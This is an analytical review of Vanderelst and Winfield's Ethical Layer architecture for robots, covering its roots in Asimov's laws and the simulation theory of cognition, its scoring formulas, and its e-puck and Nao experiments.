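# Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical robot architecture based on the simulation theory of cognition

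## What problem did the architecture address, and where did the idea come from?

The ethical robot architecture of Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield is a design for a robot controller that predicts the outcome of each of the robot's possible actions, scores those predictions against a set of ethical rules, and overrides the robot's own plan when another action scores clearly better. Vanderelst and Winfield, both then at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, first described it in a preprint, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), and then in an article, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), which appeared in *Cognitive Systems Research* in May 2018. The part that predicts and scores, which they called the Ethical Layer, sits on top of an ordinary robot controller. They tested it on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, with a second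 Nao standing in for a human.

A robot that does nothing dangerous can still let someone get hurt, for example by standing still while a person walks into a hole in the pavement. Vanderelst and Winfield wanted robots to be explicitly ethical as well as safe, meaning able to choose actions that prevent harm and to justify those choices. They argued mostly from where robotics was heading. Robots were starting to act without supervision on roads, in care and in armies, and people would expect better moral judgement from them as their abilities grew. They added Rosalind Picard's point that the freer a machine is, the more it needs moral standards.

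The phrase "explicitly ethical" goes back to James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who sorted machines into four kinds. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) defines ethical impact agents as machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. Implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out, have some ethical consideration built into their design. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to information about the situation to work out what to do. Full ethical agents do this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will; normal adult humans are the main example. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, because full ones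 might never exist and implicit ones are not enough.

### Which ethics?

Vanderelst and Winfield based the robot's ethics on consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their outcomes. They considered it a reasonable place to start because many cultures already think about morality partly in this way, and they acknowledged that a robot could use other ethical systems. Winfield had given a more practical reason in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, on the robotics site Robohub. A machine can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot whose ethics rests on duties or virtues.

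For the rules themselves they went to Isaac Asimov, whose science fiction stories of the 1940s and after feature robots with three laws in their brains:

1. A robot may not injure a human, or let a human come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey humans, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws.

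The laws' order of priority matters as much as their content. A robot should walk into danger if a human orders it to, but should ignore the order if obeying would hurt someone. The First Law differs from an ordinary safety rule because it also forbids inaction that lets a human come to harm, which obliges the robot to step in.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, treats Asimov's laws as the most straightforward consequentialist framework and uses Vanderelst and Winfield's robot as its example. That seems right for the First and Third Laws, which are about harm. It fits the Second Law less well, because that law is a duty of obedience, and a robot that evaluates only outcomes has to score "the order was carried out" as another outcome.

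Asimov's laws have many critics. Moor, for example, observed that robots that applied the First Law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, and that a robot assistant might keep interfering with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. Vanderelst and Winfield conceded that fiction looks like an odd source, but defended using the laws because, unlike utilitarianism, they were written specifically for robots and their dealings with people.

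### Checking actions by logic

Very few people had implemented ethical behaviour in a physical robot. Vanderelst and Winfield counted only Michael and Susan Anderson's work and their own laboratory's earlier experiments; everything else was theory or computer simulation. They also complained that the existing architectures for ethical robots, such as those from Ronald Arkin's and Selmer Bringsjord's groups, all relied on logic. In such a system, programmers write ethical constraints as logical formulae, and the robot uses logical inference to check whether a proposed action satisfies them.

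One example is Arkin's "ethical governor" for armed military robots, described by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. The governor sits between the robot's controller and its actuators and intercepts any lethal action before the robot carries it out. It first turns sensor data and mission information into logical assertions, for example that the robot has properly identified the target, or that the target is close to a medical facility. Then it tests the action against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, one of which forbids attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the action. Otherwise, it looks for an obligation to fire, and suppresses the action if it finds none. Arkin's group built a prototype in a simulation environment for robot missions.

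Vanderelst and Winfield adopted Arkin's idea of a separate governor that checks behaviour before execution, and they credited him for it. But they wanted to replace the reasoning inside the governor, which reminded them of "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition of programming intelligence as the manipulation of abstract symbols. They argued, citing Steven Pinker and later work in cognitive science, that human minds do not work that way.

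As an argument about robots this is rather weak. A robot need not think as people do in order to behave well, and the contrast with Arkin is also less clean than it sounds. Once the governor has given permission, it searches over weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination that does least collateral damage, which Arkin and colleagues themselves describe as utilitarian. (Their governor also encodes duties quite directly, so a duty-based robot may be easier to build than Winfield supposed.)

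Vanderelst and Winfield gave a better argument in the preprint. A logical checker can only reason about dangers that somebody has described. They wrote that a robot that simulates its surroundings can make correct predictions in situations it has never met, so its designers do not have to list every hazard in advance.

The Andersons studied where a robot's rules should come from. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), Winfield called their work the only instance he knew of an ethical machine built by training. They proposed four duties for medical settings: to respect the patient's autonomy, prevent harm to the patient, promote the patient's welfare, and distribute resources justly. The ranking could change from case to case. Vanderelst and Winfield regarded this as complementary to their own work on enforcing rules once somebody had chosen them.

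The Andersons rejected Asimov's laws because the laws can conflict. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield argued that reordering the laws case by case would resolve those conflicts too, so the Andersons' four medical duties were not a fundamental advance. In the journal article they are milder, writing that the laws serve to demonstrate the method and have no special status.

### Thinking as rehearsal

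Vanderelst and Winfield based their alternative to logic on the simulation theory of cognition, which Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University, set out in *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002). According to this theory, people think by using the same brain systems they use to perceive and act, but without making the movements.

Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, breaks the theory into three assumptions. The brain can start an action much as it normally would, then stop the signal before any muscle moves. It can produce something like a perception without input from the senses. And an action, real or suppressed, can call up the perceptions that would normally follow it. If an animal often does the same thing in the same situation and always ends up in the same new situation, it can learn the connection,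 so that merely preparing the action evokes the result. The evoked result can then prompt another suppressed action, and so on. An organism with this ability can try out a course of action before committing to it.

Brain imaging supports the first two assumptions fairly well. In one study that Hesslow cites, pianists used the same frontal and parietal areas when they played a piece and when they only imagined playing it. The third assumption, anticipation, is the one that a robot predicting consequences most resembles. Hesslow admits that there is little direct evidence for it, though there is plenty of indirect evidence.

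Roboticists had already built machines along these lines. Marques, Holland and Newcombe (2008), in *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, gave the name "functional imagination" to an agent's ability to simulate its own behaviour, predict what it would sense as a result, and benefit from doing so. (Vanderelst and Winfield took the term from a 2009 review by Hugo Marques and Owen Holland.) Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008), in *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, gave a robot called CRONOS the task of knocking down an object on a table. CRONOS imitated the human skeleton and muscles, with 42 degrees of freedom and elastic actuators, and was very hard to control. It simulated candidate movements on a detailed physical model of itself until one worked, and only then moved its real arm.

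Functional imagination can be applied to consequentialist ethics with little change. A consequentialist robot needs several actions to choose from, a prediction of where each one leads, and a way to rank the results. Functional imagination supplies the predictions without anyone suffering the bad outcomes. CRONOS evaluated a simulated action by whether the object fell over. If the test is instead whether a human comes to harm, the same loop becomes a crude form of moral deliberation.

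The finished architecture follows Hesslow only loosely. Hesslow avoids the notion of internal models and insists that simulation happens in the same mechanisms that produce movement and perception. The Ethical Layer contains explicit models of the robot, the human and the world, and Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately kept it separate from the rest of the controller. They said they based the simulator's structure on an analysis of what it had to do, because cognitive scientists had left the mechanics of simulation vague. The abstract and introduction of the 2016 preprint do not mention the simulation theory. The working design comes more directly from small wheeled robots that Winfield's group had programmed two years earlier.

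### The e-puck experiments

Winfield has said that until 2014 he thought it was impossible to build a robot that chooses its actions on ethical grounds. He changed his mind by considering why someone who sees a stranger about to walk into a hole will most likely intervene. The bystander needs both good intentions and the ability to predict what will happen to the stranger. Roboticists already routinely tested their code in simulators, so Winfield proposed running a simulator inside the robot, which could then make such predictions too.

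Winfield called the result a consequence engine, and in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014) he worked through the example of the hole. The robot has four possible next actions. The engine simulates each one along with the human's movements, then rates the danger to the robot and the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
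|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human. Here that means going ahead right and bumping into the person, which a pure safety rule would have excluded. Winfield noticed that this matches Asimov's First and Third Laws remarkably well, but added that he was not claiming such a robot is ethical in any sense a philosopher would have to accept.

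Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu then built it with e-pucks, which are small, fairly simple wheeled robots. The engine ran alongside the normal controller and vetoed bad actions. According to the team's account on Robohub, it could simulate about 30 possible actions every half second. One e-puck, the A-robot (for Asimov), carried the engine, another, the H-robot, played the human, and a marked patch of floor served as the hole. Winfield described the trials in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). With no H-robot present, the A-robot clipped the corner of the hole's edge and continued to its goal. When the H-robot was heading blindly for the hole, the A-robot prevented the fall in every run by leaving its route and cutting across the H-robot's path, which made the H-robot veer away. The A-robot then returned to its own task.

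The A-robot had a perfect record, but the conditions were favorable. The experimenters gave the A-robot the hole's location, and a tracking system followed both robots' positions. The H-robot also had a built-in reflex to turn away from obstacles, whereas a person in a hurry might step around the A-robot and walk into the hole.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, report that the e-puck program did not use the if-then logic. It scored each action with a weighted sum of how close the action brought the robot to its goal, whether it put the robot or a human in danger, and how close it brought the robot to the humans. The robot then chose the action with the highest score. With suitable weights, danger to a human outweighs everything else, so the robot can behave as it would under the if-then logic, but its priorities depend on the weights its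 programmers chose.

The team felt that "we built it and it works just fine" wasn't enough for a paper, so they added a second H-robot that headed for the hole at about the same time as the first. They chose not to program a rule for deciding between the two because they thought ethicists should write such a rule, and they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. Over 33 runs, the A-robot saved one H-robot 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times. It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, the figures that Dennis and colleagues also give.

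In the 14 failures, the A-robot had time to save one H-robot but reached neither. The videos show it starting toward one, then turning almost at once toward the other, which Winfield called dithering. The engine recalculated everything every half second and the robot kept no memory of its previous decision, so a small change could reverse its choice when the two H-robots were in nearly equal danger. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, considered having the robot remember its first decision and stick to it, but judged this "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this arena, where sticking to a choice would probably have turned many of the double losses into single rescues. Still, a robot that could never revise its first choice could not correct a mistaken one. Moor had expected explicit ethical agents to find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict, but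 this robot failed with a single principle and two people to protect.

### From e-pucks to Nao robots

By the summer of 2015 the group had switched from e-pucks to Nao robots. Winfield (2015) explained in *Towards ethical robots* that e-pucks were great robots but poorly suited to research on human-robot interaction, whereas the Nao is humanoid and can speak and gesture. The two robots have almost nothing in common, so the old code was of little use. Vanderelst, the project's postdoctoral researcher, rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch, along with the tools for running experiments and collecting data.

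In the first trials, the ethical Nao behaved much like the e-puck. It left its path, blocked the robot that was walking toward danger, and went on to its goal once the engine predicted no further harm. It did not yet speak. The e-pucks had covered only Asimov's First and Third Laws, but because the Naos could talk and listen, the robot standing in for a human could start giving orders, which brought in the Second Law.

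## How does the robot decide what to do?

Once the A-robot could take orders, it needed a way to weigh them against a human's safety and its own. The Ethical Layer does this. It sits on top of the robot's ordinary controller, which Vanderelst and Winfield describe as having three levels. The top level sets long-term goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks a goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns tasks into movements, such as raising an arm. Controllers differ a good deal, but most roughly fit this scheme.

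The Ethical Layer is a fourth level that checks proposals from the other three before the robot acts on them. Its Simulation Module predicts how each proposal would turn out for the robot and the human, and its Evaluation Module turns each prediction into a single number. The Simulation Module contains a model of the robot's controller, so it can predict which movements a goal would lead to. A goal that looks harmless can require harmful actions. For example, delivering a package might involve opening the door of room 221, which might hit somebody standing behind it.

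### Why a separate layer?

Vanderelst and Winfield could have spread the ethical checks through the controller, and they thought that human brains probably work that way. They kept the checks separate for engineering reasons. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield list five:

- Designers can use one standard layer on many kinds of robot.
- The layer is a last check before the robot acts, so it can serve as a fail-safe.
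- Engineers can examine and verify it without the rest of the controller.
- Different jobs or users can have different ethical rules.
- The layer holds all the data behind a decision, so it can produce a report when something goes wrong.

In the article, Vanderelst and Winfield kept the fail-safe and the separate checking and left out the rest. Changeable rules have risks as well as benefits. In a companion paper, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they made a helpful robot competitive or aggressive by changing the single line of code that combines the safety scores.

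The Ethical Layer is also not completely separate from the robot's ordinary controller. In the preprint, a generation module inside the Ethical Layer proposes alternative actions, but in the article the controller supplies them. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, pointed out that the controller must then already be using ethical considerations implicitly. They are right, because most of the places the A-robot considers lie on the human's path, and there would be no reason for a controller designed only for the robot's own task to propose them.

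In the e-puck design, the controller proposed every possible action. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues made a related criticism of this design in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, arguing that changing the controller to do this gives up some of the benefit of an ethical layer that engineers can test independently. In their later system, which Winfield also worked on, a Planner Module inside the ethical layer suggests new actions when none of the controller's proposals keeps the human safe.

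The preprint described a similar idea, which the article left out. If every option scored badly, the evaluation module could prompt the generation module to produce more and send it information about what had gone wrong. A robot that predicted it would hit someone with the door might then consider warning the person first. The Nao didn't need this feedback loop because it chose among five places at most, but a robot with many possible actions could not simulate them all.

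The article also leaves out an interpretation module, which would have explained the robot's decisions in words an untrained user could follow. For example, the robot might tell a woman that it had stopped her from entering room 221 because the room was dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield had not built this module for the preprint either, although they saved detailed records of the layer's internal state. The missing module seems a bigger loss than the missing feedback loop, because the Nao could choose its actions but not justify them, and their definition of an explicitly ethical robot requires both.

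### One cycle

The robots walked around an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two small tables, A and B. The experimenters designated one table as dangerous, and an overhead camera system tracked both robots. About once a second, the A-robot went through these steps:

1. **Infer the H-robot's goal.** The A-robot compares the direction of the H-robot's gaze with the direction of each table, and takes the table with the smaller angle as the goal.
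2. **List places to go.** These are both tables and three evenly spaced points on the straight line from the H-robot to its inferred goal. If the H-robot is standing still, the list contains only the tables.
3. **Drop places it cannot reach in time.** Given the two robots' speeds, the A-robot ignores any place that the H-robot would reach first.
4. **Simulate each remaining option.** Both robots walk in straight lines at their estimated speeds. If they come within 0.5 metres of each other, both stop. Otherwise each ends up at its destination.
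5. **Score the final positions.**
6. **Override the current goal if one option is clearly best.** In the article, the best option must score at least 0.2 more than the next best.

In the preprint, the cut-off for the "standing still" test is 0.05 metres per second. This must be a mistake, because the H-robot could not walk that fast, so the A-robot would never have detected it moving. The cut-off in the article is 0.005 metres per second.

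The A-robot could easily read the H-robot's goal from its gaze because the experimenters had programmed both robots to look where they were going. If a person glanced at table B while walking to table A, the A-robot would get the goal wrong. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield used the direction of walking instead, which seems more reliable.

The robot evaluates five options a second, far fewer than the e-pucks' 30 every half second. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the short list with a study of human reasoning by Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, who fitted their data best by assuming that people weigh up no more than two or three strategies at a time. A short list also keeps the robot responsive. Responsiveness was hardly a problem in this arena, because the H-robot walked at most about 3 centimetres per second and barely moved between cycles.

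The simulation contains only two points moving across a floor, with no legs, balance or sensor readings. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield call it "low-fidelity" and contrast it with full physics simulators such as Webots.

The A-robot's model of the human assumes that the human walks straight to the goal, is less safe nearer the dangerous place, stops within half a metre of the A-robot, and prefers the robot to follow orders. Every rescue depends on the assumption about stopping, because the A-robot can protect someone only by standing in the way. The H-robot, which stood in for the human, ran obstacle avoidance with the same stopping distance, so this assumption was guaranteed to hold.

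Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that a good enough model of the human may be the hardest part of the Ethical Layer to build. They argue that the model only has to suit the robot's job, and they cite a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot, RIBA, that estimates how comfortable a patient is while being lifted. Both are fair examples of narrow models that work, but each predicts one thing about a person who is cooperating or at least standing nearby. A robot that prevents accidents has to predict people who are making mistakes.

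### Scoring safety

The A-robot calculates the safety *I* of each robot from *d*, its predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous place:

I = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score lies between 0 and 1. A robot that ends up at the dangerous place scores 0.08. The score rises to 0.5 at 0.25 metres away, 0.75 at about 0.36 metres and 0.92 at half a metre. Beyond that it hardly changes, so the formula works as a soft boundary around the danger. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values gave qualitatively similar results.

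The real robots stopped half a metre short of their goals, where the formula gives a score of 0.92, so an H-robot that nobody intercepted would have stopped somewhere that counts as safe. But the A-robot intervened because its simulation placed the H-robot at the table, where the score is 0.08.

### The preprint's rule

The robot then has to combine the two safety scores. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield do this with a condition:

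- If nobody has given an order and the human's safety is above 0.75, add the robot's safety to the human's.
- Otherwise, count only the human's safety.

Vanderelst and Winfield do not work through an example with numbers, but we can put distances into their formulas. Suppose the H-robot is walking towards danger at table A, and the A-robot is on its way to table B, far from the danger. If the A-robot walks on, the H-robot ends up at table A and scores 0.08. The A-robot's own safety score is nearly 1, but it does not count because the H-robot is in danger. If the A-robot instead blocks the path 1 metre from table A, the H-robot stops 1.5 metres from it. Both robots then score almost exactly 1, so blocking wins with a total of 2.00 against 0.08.

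The A-robot would choose this option even if it had to stand at the dangerous place itself. The human would stop half a metre away and score 0.92, and the robot would score 0.08. The total of 1.00 would still be far above 0.08, so the rule makes the robot sacrifice itself when it has no better option.

Orders work differently in this version because the rule has no term for obedience. An order replaces the robot's current goal and removes the robot's own safety from the score. If the human is safe to one side and orders the robot into danger, every option gets the same score, so the Ethical Layer doesn't intervene and the robot carries out the order. If the human is walking into danger, blocking still scores about 1 against 0.08, so the robot breaks the order. This neatly puts a human's safety above orders and orders above the robot's safety, but the robot obeys only because the Ethical Layer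 doesn't override the order.

### The article's rule

In the article, Vanderelst and Winfield made obedience part of the score. It is +1 if the action carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. If the human's safety is 0.75 or less, the score is still the human's safety alone. If it is higher, the score is:

robot's safety + obedience [− or ×] 0.75

The machine-readable text of the university repository's copy garbles the operator before 0.75. It could be a minus or a multiplication sign, and the choice makes a large difference. The table gives the scores for the rescue described above, first without an order and then after the human orders the A-robot to table B.

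| Situation | A-robot's action | Score with minus | Score with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | Walks on, human reaches danger | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No order | Blocks the human | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Ordered to B | Walks on, human reaches danger | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ordered to B | Blocks the human | −0.75 | 0.25 |

With a minus sign, blocking scores higher when there is no order, but only by 0.17, which is less than the required 0.2. After an order, walking on scores higher than blocking, so the robot would obey and let the human come to harm. With a multiplication sign, blocking clears the required margin comfortably when there is no order. After an order, blocking still scores higher, but again by only 0.17, so the robot would keep walking to table B.

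Multiplication is the more likely reading because it makes 0.75 the weight on obedience, which makes sense. Obeying an order then scores 1.5 points more than disobeying it, while the robot's own safety can change the score by at most about 0.92, so an order always outweighs self-protection. But the real robot did break an order to perform a rescue, and neither reading clearly produces that result when combined with the article's 0.2 test.

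The article's error may be in its description of the test. In the preprint, the Ethical Layer intervenes if the *highest* score exceeds the *lowest* by more than 0.2, and *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* gives the same test. Suppose the A-robot could also reach the dangerous table before the human. Under the multiplication reading, going there against orders would save the human but score −0.67, because the robot would be disobedient and in danger. The gap between the highest and lowest scores would be 0.92, so the robot would carry out the best option, which is to block the human further from the table.

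The article's test has a second problem. If the A-robot can block the human either 1 metre or 0.75 metres from the danger, the two options score within 0.01 of each other. Neither has the required 0.2 lead, so a robot that followed the description literally would do nothing because it had two good ways to help. The preprint's test avoids this problem, but it doesn't stop the robot from switching back and forth between two nearly equal options, which Vanderelst and Winfield say the 0.2 margin was meant to prevent. Comparing the best option with the robot's current goal would deal with both problems. Vanderelst and Winfield deposited their code in the Zenodo research archive, and that code would show which operator and test the robot used.

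### Does it do without logic?

Vanderelst and Winfield claim that their architecture does without logic, and this is true of how the robot predicts harm. To predict whether a human walking towards a dangerous table will get hurt, the robot moves two points across a map, one for the human and one for itself. Nobody programmed in a rule that the human will get hurt unless someone stands in the way.

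The robot's ethics rely on hand-written rules. Both versions of the scoring rule start with a condition that selects one calculation if the human's safety is above 0.75 and another if it isn't. This follows the same approach as the rule for the e-puck robots, which Winfield (2014) wrote as an IF, THEN, ELSE statement. In 2025, Winfield called the e-puck rule "a logical rule" and described it as hard-wired. Dennis and Fisher likewise think the numerical scores are meant to capture logical-style reasoning about how bad an outcome is and how much humans matter compared with robots.

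The real difference from Arkin's governor is that the A-robot generates some of its facts by simulation. Simulation was supposed to spare designers from listing hazards, but the Nao experiments did not test this, because the experimenters told the A-robot which table was dangerous. The robot only had to predict who would end up there.

Bremner and colleagues later wrote that scoring ethics with a single number is efficient and easy to tune, but makes a decision hard for people to understand and hard to verify formally. They replaced the score with if-then-else statements that follow the order of Asimov's laws. The article's rule supports their criticism, because a reader has to do arithmetic to find out whether the robot will disobey an order so that it can save someone. With an if-then rule, the reader could see this directly.

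Vanderelst and Winfield are not quite consistent about how much they claim. In their discussion, they first say that the paper presents an alternative to the logic-based AI that dominates the field, then call their approach "an additional method rather than an alternative", which describes the robot better.

### Does it follow cognitive science?

The claim that the simulation theory of cognition inspired the design is even weaker. Vanderelst and Winfield say they built the Simulation Module "in an ad hoc fashion". The preprint never invokes the theory, yet it describes essentially the same robot, with the same safety formula and the same five places to go. They seem to have added the theory between the preprint of September 2016 and the final revision of April 2017. They added the study of how few strategies people consider at the same time, so it cannot have been the original reason for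 the short list.

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that the finished module meets Marques and Holland's requirements for functional imagination because the robot represents situations and sensory states that have not happened, evaluates them, and compares several actions. Most of these requirements are easy to meet, since a chess program also represents positions that have not occurred, evaluates them, and compares several moves. The requirement that would set a robot apart is predicting sensory states, but the Nao's simulation predicts only where the two robots will stand.

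In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield distinguish prediction by simulation from prediction by association, in which a robot stores or learns which outcome follows which action. Their example of association is a neural network, built by Tom Ziemke, Dan-Anders Jirenhed and Hesslow, that predicted how a robot's sensory input would change when the robot acted. This is very close to what Hesslow means by anticipation. Vanderelst and Winfield chose explicit simulation because it copes better with unfamiliar situations. That was a good engineering reason, but the choice took their design further from Hesslow's theory, which the article's title credits.

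## What did the experiments with Nao robots show?

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments, one for each behavior that Asimov's laws require of a robot. It should protect itself when nothing more important is at stake, obey an order even at its own risk, rescue a human even at its own risk, and rescue a human even against orders. All four experiments used the same code and differed only in the robots' starting goals, which table counted as dangerous, and whether the H-robot gave an order.

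### The set-up

The Naos were about 60 cm tall. A blue one carried the Ethical Layer and served as the A-robot, and a red one served as the H-robot. Both wore clip-on helmets with reflective beads. Four overhead cameras tracked the beads 30 times a second to determine each robot's position and orientation. Tables A and B had their own bead patterns and never moved. A desktop computer received the tracking data and controlled both robots over WiFi, so neither robot had to work out where it was.

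At the start of each trial, both robots walked to fixed starting points. The H-robot could then order the A-robot aloud to go to location A or location B. The A-robot used speech recognition software to detect these two orders.

The A-robot walked at up to 0.08 metres per second and the H-robot at up to 0.03. Vanderelst and Winfield slowed the H-robot to give the A-robot more opportunity to intercept it. At these speeds, the H-robot takes over a minute to walk 2 metres and the A-robot takes 25 seconds. A person covers that distance in a couple of seconds, so a Nao would rarely get in front of a pedestrian.

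### The four experiments

| Experiment | Dangerous table | H-robot | A-robot's first goal | Order | What the A-robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | B | Stands still | B | None | Went to A |
| Obedience | B | Stands still | B | Go to B | Went to B |
| Rescue | A | Walks to A | B | None | Blocked the H-robot, then went to B |
| Rescue against an order | A | Walks to A | B | Go to B | Blocked the H-robot, then went to B |

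In the self-preservation experiment, the H-robot stood still, so the A-robot considered only the two tables. The Ethical Layer interrupted its walk to B and sent it to A. (Both versions of the paper call B the safe place in one sentence, but this is a slip.)

In the obedience experiment, the A-robot walked to B, the dangerous location, because the H-robot told it to. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield plot the difference between the best and worst scores during these trials, which stays at zero. The Ethical Layer therefore never intervened, and a robot without one would also have gone to B. This result is informative only when compared with the self-preservation experiment. That experiment was identical except that the H-robot gave no order, and the A-robot turned away from B.

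In the rescue experiment, the A-robot left its route to B and got in front of the H-robot, which stopped. The A-robot then continued to B. It came closer to the dangerous table than the H-robot did, and Vanderelst and Winfield take this as evidence that it puts a human's safety above its own. But they do not say how close it came. Under their formula, a robot half a metre from danger still scores 0.92, so the A-robot may have given up very little safety. A harder test would have required the A-robot to stand at the dangerous table to save the H-robot. The scoring rule implies that it would go there, but the experiments did not test this.

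The rescue also depended on the H-robot staying where it stopped. A person blocked for a moment would probably walk on once the robot left. The Ethical Layer keeps running, so the A-robot might return and block the person again, but Vanderelst and Winfield describe no trial that tested this.

One weakness of the experiment on rescue against an order, visible in the table, is that the H-robot ordered the A-robot to go to B, where it was going anyway. A robot that had not heard the order would have behaved the same way. There was also no penalty for carrying out the order late, so the A-robot postponed it and never had to refuse it outright.

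A control run in the preprint partly addresses this problem. Vanderelst and Winfield made A the safe table and B the dangerous one, and the H-robot again walked to A and ordered the A-robot to B. This time the A-robot went directly to B, despite the danger to itself. So it did hear and follow orders while the H-robot was walking, and it delayed following them only when the H-robot was in danger. The article omits this run, which would have strengthened it.

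Bremner and colleagues later rebuilt the four experiments with new decision code, again using two Naos in an arena of the same size. In their version of the last experiment, the H-robot walked towards the dangerous table and ordered the other robot to go there too. The other robot first blocked the H-robot, then walked to the dangerous table as ordered. This is a better test because a single run shows human safety taking priority over obedience, and obedience taking priority over self-protection. However, the result supports Vanderelst and Winfield's scoring rule only indirectly, because the new code chose actions by if-then statements.

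The number of trials was small. Vanderelst and Winfield plot five for self-preservation, refer back to that plot in their captions for obedience and rescue, and give no number for rescue against an order. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, confirms that there were five rescue trials. Bremner and colleagues present one trial per experiment, which they describe as representative of several. None of these papers reports a failure in the four experiments, but five successes are weak evidence of reliability. A robot that failed 45% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time.

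### Two humans in danger

The preprint includes another experiment, which Vanderelst and Winfield left out of the article. They added a second H-robot, made both tables dangerous and sent one H-robot to each. They did not change the Ethical Layer, because the code could already handle several humans by adding their safety scores together.

When Vanderelst and Winfield made one H-robot walk as fast as the A-robot, the A-robot saved the other, slower one, whichever table it was heading for. They thought a reasonable rescuer would do the opposite, going first to whoever was closest to danger and then trying to save the other. In ten more trials they set both H-robots to the same speed, and small random differences in the robots' actual speeds determined which one the A-robot tried to save.

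The sum of the two safety scores explains this. Suppose the A-robot can stop the slow human 1 metre from danger or the fast human 0.5 metres from it. It simulates one action at a time, so in each simulation the other human reaches a dangerous table.

| A-robot's action | Slow human's safety | Fast human's safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the slow human at 1 m | 0.999 | 0.076 | 1.075 |
| Blocks the fast human at 0.5 m | 0.076 | 0.924 | 1.000 |

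The A-robot goes to the slow human for an extra 0.075. This is a poor reason, because the human's score of 0.924 is already well above the 0.75 that the robot treats as safe.

It also ignores how much time each human has left. If both are 2 metres from danger, and one walks at 0.08 metres per second and the other at 0.03, the fast one reaches danger after 25 seconds and the slow one after 67. A robot that blocked the fast one just in time would have about 40 seconds left for the slow one, enough to walk the length of the arena. To find this plan, the robot would have to simulate two rescues in a row.

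The scoring rule may have caused a second bias, which Vanderelst and Winfield do not mention. In the preprint, the A-robot counts its own safety only if the human's score is above 0.75. With two humans, the sum of their scores passes 0.75 as soon as one of them is safe, so the robot's own safety counts even if the other human is walking into danger. To stop a human half a metre from a table, the A-robot has to stand at the table, where it scores 0.08. To stop one at 1 metre, it stands half a metre away and scores 0.92. If the code followed the preprint's rule literally, this difference would have far outweighed the 0.075 difference between the humans, and the A-robot would have chosen the slow human mainly because this kept it safer.

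Winfield reports five further trials with two H-robots, in which the A-robot ran the same code and started midway between the danger zones. In three trials it set off towards one H-robot and then switched to the other, as the e-pucks had done in 2014. He calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". In *Could we make a moral machine*, however, he captions a video of the Nao dilemma with the remark that the indecisive robot can save both H-robots.

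Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that people could regard the robot's behaviour in the two-human experiment as unethical, and that they had not foreseen it. They proposed verification, in which engineers systematically check the decision software for unwanted behaviour. A separate Ethical Layer makes this easier. Verification is only partly reassuring, because engineers can verify a rule such as "go to the most urgent case first" only if somebody has thought to write it down. Here the designers learned that they needed such a rule only after seeing the robot act against it.

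The article omits this experiment, so its readers see four successes and no failure, which makes the research look tidier than it was. However, the article's abstract limits its claim to "simple test scenarios", a restriction missing from the preprint's abstract.

### How strong is the evidence?

The four experiments show that one program can make a real robot, despite its imprecise walking, put a human's safety first, orders second and its own safety third. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote the scoring rule to produce this order and designed each scene to display part of it, so success mostly confirms that the program worked as intended. The two-human trial is more informative because its result surprised them.

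The cameras and the experimenters perceived the surroundings for the robot, so the trials did not test whether it could do this itself. A robot in a hospital corridor would have to find the people around it with its own sensors and recognise a wet floor as a hazard. If it made a mistake at either step, even the best scoring rule could be useless.

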